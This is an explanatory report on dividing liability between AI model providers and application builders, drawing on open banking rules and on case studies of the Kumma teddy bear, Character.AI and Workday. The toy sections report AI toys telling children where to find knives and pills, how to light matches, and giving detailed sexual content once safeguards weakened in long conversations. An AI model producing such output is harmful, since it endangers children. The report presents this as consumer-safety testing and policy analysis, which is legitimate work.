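# Dividing responsibility between AI model providers and application builders: what open banking offers

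## The firms in open banking and in AI applications, and how a loss can be divided

Open banking lets people share their bank account data with outside firms, or pay through those firms, over a software connection called an application programming interface (API). The bank or other firm that keeps the account is the data holder, and it must give the outside firm access when the user asks. The outside firm is a third-party provider, such as a budgeting app that reads a user's transactions or a checkout service that starts a payment directly from the user's account. The FCA's *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (2025), a research note from Britain's financial regulator, uses "open banking" for bank transaction data and "open finance" for the same idea extended to insurance, mortgages, pensions and other products.

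Many AI applications rest on a similar connection. A model provider trains a general-purpose AI model and offers it to other firms through an API. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, and adds that firms frequently adapt them to particular fields. An application builder is a firm that adapts such a model and offers the result to users, for example as a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot. When the product harms someone, either firm may have caused the harm, and the law often does not settle which of them is liable. Banks and third-party providers faced a version of this problem earlier, and legislators wrote rules for it.

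### From shared passwords to APIs

Outside firms used screen scraping to read bank accounts well before banks offered APIs. *Open Banking, APIs, and Liability Issues* (2019), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how a data aggregator would ask the consumer for her bank login, then use software to sign in as her and copy what was on the page.

A firm that needed only three months of transactions could use the user's password to reach everything else it unlocked, and the bank's records showed an ordinary login by the user. If money then went missing, those records did little to help establish whether the user, the aggregator or someone who had stolen the password from the aggregator was responsible.

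With an API, the user logs in at the bank, and the bank issues the third-party provider a token, a string of characters that works as a limited key. Osterrieder (2026) points out in a lecture on open banking that the third-party provider never receives the password and that every access leaves a log entry. He says scraping lasted so long because banks had no reason to build APIs that would help their competitors until the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) forced them to. The Government of Canada's *Consumer-driven banking in Canada* also presents APIs as the replacement for scraping, but they have not fully replaced it. Jevglevskaja and Buckley, who compare the EU, Britain and Australia, report that millions of Australians hand over their bank logins, and that no country had formally outlawed the practice when they wrote. They want Australia to ban it, partly to protect people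 in financial hardship who use payday loans.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a user in Britain wants to pay a shop £200 through a third-party provider's checkout. Open Banking UK's *Payment Initiation API Profile*, a technical standard for banks and the firms that connect to them, breaks the payment into six steps.

1. The user agrees the payment with the third-party provider. For a one-off payment the consent covers a specific amount to a specific payee, according to the customer guidelines of OBIE (2020), the body that built the British system.
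2. The third-party provider registers the intended payment with the bank, and the bank sends back a reference. At this point the bank may not know which customer or account is involved, as Santander notes in its own API documentation.
3. The third-party provider sends the user to the bank. (In a variant, the bank contacts the user on a separate device.) The bank checks the user's identity, shows her the payment as registered and asks her to approve it. She can accept or reject the whole, but not parts of it. If she approves, the third-party provider gets its token.
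4. The third-party provider may ask whether the account holds enough money. The bank answers yes or no.
5. The third-party provider submits the order, and the bank processes it.
6. The third-party provider can check what has become of the payment.

Step 3 matters most for liability because the bank asks the user directly, before any money moves, whether they agree. Until then, the bank has only the third-party provider's word that the user agreed to anything.

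The third-party provider sees the order and its status, but PSD2, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, forbids it to hold the user's money, request data it does not need, store sensitive payment data, or change the amount or the payee. The bank sees the account and controls the money. It must treat the order like one that came directly from the user, unless it has objective reasons not to. It may deny a third-party provider access only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the incident to the regulator immediately. The shop receives the money and any details the user explicitly agreed to share.

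Payment firms must also keep records. Article 29 of *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, a chapter of the detailed rules for payment services, requires a unique identifier for each session, synchronised timestamps and a log of all relevant transaction data. The bank and the third-party provider should therefore each have a record of the same £200 transaction, and an investigator can compare the two.

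### One request to an AI application

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) illustrates a formal model of safety spending with travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to serve customers. Suppose one such agency has built its own chatbot on a model API, which makes it the application builder. A user asks the chatbot whether she can cancel a booking and get a refund.

The agency's software combines her question with standing instructions on how the model should behave, the conversation so far and perhaps the agency's booking terms, and sends the combined text to the model API. The model generates an answer, and the API returns it to the agency's software, which may check it before showing it to her. In this case the answer is that she has a legal right to a full refund. She has no such right, and she loses £800 when she cancels.

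Often there is another firm between the model provider and the application builder. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how major cloud companies supply ready-made AI capabilities that other organisations build into their products. An agency that gets its model this way connects to the cloud company's API and may have no dealings with the firm that trained the model.

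| Party | Sees | Controls | Can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her question and the final answer | Whether to act on the answer | A copy of the conversation |
| Application builder | The question, its own instructions and documents, the answer, and what the user does next in the app | Instructions, documents, checks on answers, any actions the software may take | The whole exchange |
| Cloud reseller, if any | The request and the answer as they cross its servers | Access to its API, and any filters it adds | Requests, answers, billing data |
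| Model provider | The request and the answer if it runs the servers; possibly neither if a reseller does | Training, built-in refusals, terms of use, access to its own API | Requests and answers it receives, and the model version |

The last column lists what each party can record. What the firms actually keep, and for how long, depends largely on their contracts and product settings. These are a weaker basis for record-keeping than Article 29, yet records matter more for AI applications because the same model may answer the same question differently a month later. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for British policymakers, cites research that ranks saving a time-stamped copy of the system, as it was when the harm occurred, as the top measure for holding AI firms to account.

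Brown also judges that selling access through an API gives the model's developer a high level of control over use, because it can add technical limits to the legal ones. The firm that connects may lack the expertise to correct errors in the underlying model. Reed and colleagues observe, however, that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them, while the firms that adapt the models, which are often smaller, work closer to where harm occurs. Some risks come only from combining the model with the application. The chatbot's wrong answer might come from the model's tendency to invent legal rights, from an out-of-date document that the agency supplied, or from both. The model provider may well have received that document as part of the request, but it had no way of telling that the terms had changed.

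### Lining up the two chains

In open banking, a bank runs an API, and a third-party provider connects to it to offer users a service. Model providers and application builders have the same arrangement, so for questions of liability, the bank corresponds to the model provider and the third-party provider to the application builder.

In open banking, the bank has its own contract with the user. It knows who she is, holds her money, and can put £200 back in her account. An AI model provider usually has no contract with the user of another firm's application and may not know that she exists.

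The contracts between the firms differ too. PSD2 says that a third-party provider needs no contract with the bank in order to connect, so legislators could not leave the division of losses to the two firms' own terms. An application builder, by contrast, accepts the terms of the model provider or the reseller before it sends a single request. Those terms can settle who pays whom between the firms. They do not bind the person harmed, a gap that Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count among the failings of current law. (The comparison has other limits, chiefly that a payment has a fixed amount and payee while a model's answer can be almost any text.)

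### Four questions for any scheme

A scheme for dividing losses between such firms needs rules on who may connect, who pays the user first, who bears the final loss, and who must prove what.

Open banking schemes typically require a firm to be accredited before it can connect to banks. Accreditation is official permission, given after checks on the firm's security, management and ability to pay claims. A bank cannot refuse an accredited firm just because it would rather not deal with it, whereas a model provider chooses its own customers and sets its own conditions.

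A user who loses money wants it back before the firms have finished arguing. A scheme can therefore name a first payer, a party that must compensate her at once, whoever turns out to be at fault. CGAP's *Liability in Open Finance*, a blog post from a financial inclusion group, reports that British banks typically refund unauthorised payments (those the account holder did not consent to) and then settle the matter with the third-party provider. The post also reports research in favour of letting users complain to any firm involved. That would spare the user from working out who was at fault, which she has no way of doing in the travel example.

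The firm that pays first can have a right of recourse, which lets it recover the money from the party at fault. A scheme can fix the final shares in advance or let them follow fault. Colorado let them follow fault in a 2026 law on automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that, in the discrimination claims the law covers, developers and deployers share fault according to what each did wrong. A scheme can also use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the liable firms and leaves that firm to recover the others' shares. This helps the injured person most when one of the firms has no money.

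Sharing a loss by fault works only if someone can show who was at fault. Whoever has the burden of proof loses on any disputed fact they cannot prove. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds that existing law makes each company's contribution difficult to prove when separate companies supply the training data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. It proposes borrowing from the American superfund rules on cleaning up polluted sites, so that each contributing company would owe its share unless it could show otherwise. It argues for this because the companies hold the evidence, and an injured person would need either experts to probe the system from outside or access to the companies' own systems. The traveller has, at best, a copy of the conversation. If she has to prove which firm caused the bad answer, she will probably lose, even if the law's rules for dividing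 the final loss are fair.

### Why it matters who bears the loss

Liability serves both to compensate for losses and to give firms a reason to prevent harm. For prevention, the economics of accident law offers a rule of thumb that the cost should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Darapaneni and colleagues, who take the rule from Steven Shavell's 1987 work, warn that when several parties could each help prevent the harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to spend too little on prevention.

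Suppose, using invented figures, that the travel chatbot's bad advice causes losses of £100,000 a year. The agency could check each answer against its current booking terms, which would cost £10,000 a year and prevent £60,000 of losses. The model provider could train the model to stop giving legal advice it cannot support, which would also cost £10,000 a year and prevent a different £30,000. Nobody can prevent the remaining £10,000. Each firm takes its precaution only if doing so saves it money.

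| Who bears the losses | Precautions taken | Losses that remain | Losses plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | None | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Agency alone | Agency's check | £40,000 | £50,000 |
| Agency 80%, model provider 20% | Agency's check | £40,000 | £50,000 |
| Half each | Both | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Model provider alone | Provider's training | £70,000 | £80,000 |

With a 20 per cent share of the loss, the model provider would have to spend £10,000 on training to save £6,000, so it leaves the model as it is. Its share has to exceed a third before the training pays for itself, and the agency's share has to exceed a sixth.

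These figures treat the agency as the model provider's only customer. If twenty agencies each lose £30,000 a year to the same fault, the training saves £600,000, and a 2 per cent share of the losses is enough to make it worthwhile for the provider. This is a fairly strong reason to put some of the cost of model-wide faults on the model provider, though it doesn't apply to losses caused by an agency's out-of-date documents.

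The legal split matters less where firms can easily bargain with each other. An agency that bears the whole loss could pay the model provider to do the training, since the agency would gain £30,000 from something that costs £10,000. But a small builder on standard terms is in a poor position to negotiate such a deal. In Tsoy's model, the provider may underinvest even though it bargains with each firm over fees, because the fees do not fully repay it for the benefits of a safer model.

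Users can also prevent some losses by reading the booking terms, and a guaranteed refund gives them less reason to do so. The sums also hold only if the firms can pay. An agency with only £5,000 can lose no more than that, so making it liable for £100,000 will not lead it to spend £10,000 on checks. That is a good reason to check a firm's finances, or require insurance, before it connects.

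## A toy built on a model API: control by contract and suspension

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sells Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear. In 2025 the bear ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so FoloToy was the application builder and OpenAI the model provider. FoloToy did not need accreditation from a public body before connecting to OpenAI's API. When a consumer group showed that the bear gave answers unfit for children, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access under its own contract.

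### What PIRG tested

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four AI toys for its toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One could not stay connected to the internet. The other three were a stuffed rocket from Curio, a small robot called Miko 3, and Kumma. The researchers asked each of these about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

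Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge the mature topics. Kumma did worse on household dangers. Running on GPT-4o, it said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be, sometimes while also advising the child to ask an adult. In long conversations, its safeguards largely failed. After a researcher raised one sexual topic, the bear described sexual practices in detail, added themes the researcher had not mentioned and asked which sounded most fun.

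PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The toys also answered the same question differently at different times, so the group presents its results as a sample. The results show that Kumma could fail badly, but not how often it did so with real children.

Customers could switch Kumma to other models through a web page. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, so nothing OpenAI did to its own model could have prevented that answer.

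There is evidence against both FoloToy and OpenAI for the answers that did come from GPT-4o. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, yet Curio's rocket refused most of the same questions. That suggests FoloToy's safeguards were weak, though PIRG could not establish which model the rocket used. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, which is roughly what happened with the bear. Either firm could have reduced this risk, FoloToy by ending conversations after a few minutes or OpenAI by making the model's safeguards reliable for longer.

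### The suspension, and the uncertain return

When PIRG asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require firms using its models to "keep minors safe". It said that it gave these firms tools to detect harmful content and monitored its services for violations. It also confirmed that it did not permit anyone under 13 to use its models. PIRG asked why OpenAI then let toymakers build products for young children on them.

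The report came out on Thursday 13 November 2025. The next day, according to Futurism, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, stopped selling all its products. FoloToy insists in *Building AI Toys for Families* that the pause in sales was its own choice and "not a regulatory requirement". That is true, since no regulator had ordered anything.

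FoloToy was returning the bear to sale by 25 November. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* quotes a company statement from that date describing "a full week" of review and testing. FoloToy said it had upgraded its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system. The company itself decided when the work was good enough to resume sales.

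It is not clear whether OpenAI ever restored FoloToy's access. Gizmodo inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension because FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, drew the same conclusion but qualified it with "seemingly". However, MustShareNews reported that Kumma now used Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance.

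In March 2026 PIRG found FoloToy advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and asked OpenAI about it. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. A direct statement from the provider is better evidence than a line on a shop page, so OpenAI had most likely not restored access by then. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have. Landymore also suggests that it could have opened a new account under another name, or used one of the OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. It could also have gained access through a reseller.

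OpenAI may not always know which toys it supplies, either. PIRG had also got sexually explicit answers from a plastic bunny made by another company, Alilo. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, the company was investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic over its API at all. A suspension works only if the provider can match a product to an account on its system. This is easier for banks, because a third-party provider must identify itself when it connects.

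### What later tests found

PIRG retested Kumma after the changes and found it "better behaved", a phrase FoloToy now quotes in its own defence. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media and technology for families, found worse results when it tested several other AI toys that January. Although all of them had safeguards on sensitive topics, 27 per cent of their outputs were unsuitable for children.

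PIRG's next annual report, in November 2026, covered seven chatbot toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two other toys failed. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first. Both toys' safeguards weakened as the conversation went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

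Kumma's improvement is good evidence that a builder can fix much of this problem without waiting for a better model. It is weaker evidence that suspension works, because FoloToy lost its supplier, its sales and its reputation within about a day, and nobody can say which loss prompted the fix. Alilo also had bad publicity and did not fix its toy, so publicity alone may not be enough, but two companies are too few to be sure.

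### The terms a builder accepts

OpenAI could act so quickly because FoloToy had already agreed to terms that allowed it to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish terms that a builder accepts when it opens an account. The providers revise these terms often, and the clauses described below on identity checks, suspension, damages and indemnities were in force in 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different usage policies on products for children. OpenAI lets builders make them if they keep the children safe and follow child-privacy law. Anthropic also allows such products, with extra safeguards. Google forbids builders to use its models in any service aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report. PIRG nevertheless found five toys on sale that claimed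 to run on Google's Gemini, and more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's systems. Some sellers misspelled the names of the products they said they used, so not all of these claims are reliable.

Model providers do little to check developers at sign-up. For its March 2026 report, PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the group meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, including Anthropic's, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone adds that Anthropic never showed its extra rules on products for minors to developers who registered as individuals instead of organisations.

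Since April 2025, OpenAI has required an identity check for some of its more advanced models. Someone at the customer must submit a government-issued identity document, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned firm to return to those models under a new name. But the check does not cover what the customer is building, whether the product is safe or whether the firm could pay a claim. Official accreditation in open banking also covers the firm's security and finances.

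The provider relies on monitoring after sign-up. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspect text, to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. In a case like Kumma's, a classifier would have to detect that the speaker is a child. The request may or may not contain a clue, such as an instruction to speak as a friendly bear. As far as is publicly known, PIRG's testers found Kumma's failures before OpenAI's monitoring did.

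If a provider finds a violation, it can suspend the account. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer. Google's general API terms allow it to suspend without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken those terms. Anthropic's terms also exclude any liability for the customer's losses during a suspension.

### Who pays under the contract

Suppose a toymaker pays a model provider $2,000 a month (the figures here are invented). After two years, one of the toymaker's talking bears explains to a six-year-old how to light a match. The child is badly burned, and a court orders the toymaker to pay the family $400,000. The toymaker wants the provider to pay part of that sum.

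It first has to show that the provider broke the contract. This is hard, because the providers supply their models "as is", without promising that the answers will be accurate or suitable, and leave it to the builder to check them. If the toymaker gets past that disclaimer, it meets a cap on damages. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the same basic formula:

**maximum damages = fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event**

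The toymaker paid $2,000 a month for 12 months, so it can recover at most $24,000, or 6 per cent of the award, and must pay the other $376,000 itself. Under Google's general API terms, the cap is based on only six months of fees, which would halve it to $12,000. If the toymaker had been a customer for only three months when the accident happened, the cap would have been $6,000 under either formula. The cap depends on the customer's fees, whatever the size of the injury. OpenAI's version has exceptions, including gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

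The cap does not bind the family, who never agreed to it, so they could try to sue OpenAI directly for the full $400,000. But OpenAI's business customers agree to indemnify it, which means they promise to cover its costs when a third party brings a claim that arises from their applications or from use that breaks its policies. The cap does not limit what they owe under that promise. If the family won against OpenAI, OpenAI could demand the money from the toymaker.

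The providers give indemnities too, but for intellectual property claims. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend paying business customers if a third party sues them for infringement through the model, and Google does the same for certain services on its cloud platform. All three attach conditions. A builder loses the protection, for instance, if its own material caused the infringement.

| What happens | Who bears the cost under typical terms |
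|---|---|
| A copyright owner sues the builder over the model's training data | Provider, subject to conditions |
| An injured user sues the builder | Builder, with at most a year's fees back from the provider |
| An injured user sues the provider over the builder's product | Builder, if the claim falls within its indemnity |
| The builder loses sales during a suspension | Builder |

The provider indemnifies its customers against copyright suits, and they indemnify it against claims over their products. This gives the provider a right to recover nearly everything from the builder, who has a right to recover very little in return. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small toymaker will usually have to accept the standard ones.

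A provider's indemnity is worth only as much as the builder can pay. If the toymaker has $50,000 and no insurance, a provider that lost in court to the family would have to bear the remaining $350,000. That should give providers a reason to ask about a builder's assets or insurance before it connects, as open banking regulators do. PIRG had to supply little information at sign-up, which suggests that providers do not yet see such claims as a serious risk. A court may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer or cap, and whether an injured user can sue the upstream firm depends on local law.

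### Can this replace public rules?

Speed is the best argument for the private arrangement. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published, without needing a new law, a hearing or a foreign government's cooperation. American public authorities moved much more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had ordered OpenAI and six other companies in September 2025 to report on how their chatbots affect children. Senators were still urging the agency in March 2026 to use its full authority over AI toys, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). California's pause on sales of chatbot toys for under-16s takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

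There is also a reasonable case for holding the builder responsible first. FoloToy chose the bear, the customers, the standing instructions and the length of the conversations. OpenAI says that its rules apply to every developer on its API and that it takes action against those who break them. FoloToy has helped the providers' case by saying that its system-level rules, not the behaviour of any one model, keep children safe. A provider can add that it could not sell access for $2,000 a month if each customer might bring a $400,000 claim against it, and that licensing every builder would shut out small firms with harmless products. These are serious points, but the argument about price is a better reason for having some limit on liability than for setting it as low as one year's fees.

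R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, objects that the providers leave the work of protecting children to "unvetted third parties". She also finds it inconsistent that a company that has not released a chatbot for young children lets anyone with a credit card make one from the same technology. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, wants the providers to keep their models out of children's products by scrutinizing the firms that buy access more closely. This criticism seems right for toys. Asking at sign-up whether a product is for children is easy, and Anthropic already does it, but the question will do little good unless someone looks at the product after the builder answers yes.

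Suspension also cuts a builder off from only one provider's models. FoloToy says its toys do not depend on any single model provider by default, and Kumma could already run on Mistral's model when PIRG first tested it. A builder that loses one API can connect to another within days, and the second provider has no duty to ask why the first suspended it. By contrast, when an open banking regulator withdraws a firm's accreditation, the firm loses access to every bank in the scheme.

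The provider writes the rules, decides whether a customer has broken them and chooses the penalty, and it earns money from the customers it judges. This can make it too lenient with a large customer or too harsh with a small one that is in the news. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, so outsiders cannot tell what FoloToy would have had to do to regain access. A builder that thinks the provider has made a mistake can ask it to reconsider, but may have no independent body to appeal to. Under PSD2, by contrast, a bank that blocks a third-party provider has to explain the block to the regulator. The arrangement between model providers and builders is closer to the private contracts between American banks and data aggregators.

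Neither the usage policy nor a suspension gives families a remedy. The policy is a promise from the builder to the provider, so a parent generally cannot enforce it. Suspending FoloToy may have protected children from further conversations of the same kind, but it did not entitle anyone who had already bought a bear to a refund, and it could have left a toy that ran on a single model unable to talk. In November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to voluntarily stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s, warn families who had already bought one and offer them refunds.

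## Character.AI and Google: when an upstream supplier can be sued in the United States

A family that gets nothing from the contract between a model provider and a toymaker can still sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that others wrongfully cause. The toymaker is the obvious defendant, but American courts have only begun to decide whether such a family can also sue the upstream firm whose technology the toymaker used. An important early ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, against Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI.

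### What Garcia alleged

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. Users of the app talk to chatbots that play characters, and he mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives her account of what followed. He became addicted to the app within a couple of months, spent more time alone, quit his basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the chatbots. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over.

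Character Technologies, which makes the app, had its own language model, whereas FoloToy rented one through an API. Google's involvement began before the app existed, when the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a conversational model called LaMDA as Google engineers. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some Google employees warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

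In 2023 Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders.

Garcia sued Character Technologies for selling a defective product, for negligence and for failing to warn of the dangers, among other claims. She argued that Google was liable as a supplier on two separate grounds, because it had supplied a component of the app and because it had knowingly helped Character Technologies to do wrong.

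### What the court decided in May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before considering any evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would make the defendants liable. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest continue. She did not rule on whether either company had done anything wrong.

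Florida imposes strict liability on the makers of defective products, but the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, which has defeated suits over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. The design claims included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to exclude indecent content and the characters' human mannerisms. She drew on an earlier Florida decision that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a case where the plaintiff alleged the app had distracted a driver.

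This distinction seems harder on application builders than on model providers, because builders choose features like age checks, while much of what a model contributes is words. But Conway did accept the humanlike manner of the language model itself as an alleged defect. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that so early in the case.

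Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations enough for the claim to continue. The allegation about the model seems stronger than the one about chips. A firm that rents out chips may have no say in what its customer builds with them, so a later court might well refuse to count computing power as a contribution to the design.

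To claim that Google had helped Character Technologies do wrong, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial assistance. Routine business services don't count as substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim over terrorists' use of Twitter, which was open to everyone. Conway distinguished Google's services because, on Garcia's account, Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. As evidence of knowledge, she pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. On this reasoning, a provider that sells the same API to anyone with a credit card is fairly safe, but one that makes special arrangements for a large customer is more exposed.

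Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic.

### A settlement before trial

No jury weighed these competing accounts. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to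 settle lawsuit* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google paid anything or how the defendants divided the cost.

Lawyers can still cite the ruling in other cases, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The court did not decide whether Google had supplied any part of the app, whether that part was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death. Other courts could also disagree about whether such software is a product. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit, filed in March 2026, in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service. The free-speech defence is also unsettled. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a book chapter on American law, reports that legal scholars disagree about how far the Constitution protects what models generate.

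### How the component-parts doctrine works

Conway's test for component suppliers comes from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier can be liable in either of two situations:

- **Defective part.** The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
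- **Substantial participation.** The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Under this doctrine, a supplier that sells a part without defects and does not help design the finished product is therefore not liable, even if that product is dangerous.

Two older cases suggest that designing a part to fit a customer's product does not count as substantial participation, but helping to design the product itself can. Conway cited a Florida case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court held that this was not enough, since most components are designed to work within a particular product. The law firm Hodgson Russ describes a Minnesota case about a motor inside a ventilator. The motor maker had consulted repeatedly with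 the ventilator maker, recommended which motor to use and helped design the ventilator, and the court refused to let it out of the case.

Suppose the talking bear from the previous section, which explained to a six-year-old how to light a match, ran on a model from one of three suppliers.

A supplier that only sells the toymaker API access, with the same documentation every customer gets, took no part in designing the bear, so the family must show that the model itself was defective. Instructions for lighting a match are harmless to most adults, and a court may well find nothing wrong with a general-purpose model that gives them. The family would have a better argument if the model normally refused such requests from children but stopped refusing after half an hour of conversation. That fault would affect any long conversation with a child, whatever product the model was in.

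A supplier is more exposed to liability if it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples for a particular purpose. If its engineers train the model to chat with young children as a bear, they have made a part specifically for a children's toy. A court could then judge the model by that use and find it defective if it tells small children how to light matches. Under the car-seat decision, the tailoring alone would probably not count as substantial participation in designing the toy. If the customer does the fine-tuning through a self-service tool, the supplier is closer to one that only sells access, because the customer picks the examples. The supplier could still be liable if its tool removed the model's existing safeguards.

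A supplier faces the most legal risk when it helps design the application. Its staff might advise the toymaker on the bear's standing instructions, how long conversations can last and which filters to install. The family could then argue that the combination was unsafe and that the supplier, like the motor maker, had helped to put it together. They would no longer have to prove that the model was faulty.

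This gives providers an incentive to stay out of their customers' product design. Hodgson Russ tells suppliers that participation in integrating their products is "inherently risky". A model provider that works with a toymaker on safety could face more liability than one that makes no checks, although campaigners want providers to pay closer attention to toys. Reviewing a toy and refusing to supply its maker does not necessarily count as designing it, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against the review.

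*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws a broader set of factors from the same body of law, including each firm's expertise, whether it should have foreseen the use, how far it participated, and the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient. Under these factors, a provider could not escape liability just by staying uninvolved, but it would find it harder to predict what a court would decide.

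### Workday as its customers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, tests a different theory. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening features. He and three other named applicants blame discrimination by the software. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) recounts the main decisions.

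In July 2024 the court allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, meaning the claim that it did part of their work on their behalf. The judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer could use a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet would take no part in deciding whom to hire. The applicants said that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is work that an employer's own staff traditionally do.

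The court made the same distinction in May 2025, when it let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. They can join only if Workday's AI features processed their applications, not if the software merely applied criteria an employer had set. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

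Workday still denies that it belongs in the case. In November 2026 it asked the court to break up the age group, and in a separate filing it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. On 9 March 2027 the court will hear the applicants' request to bring a full class action. It has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

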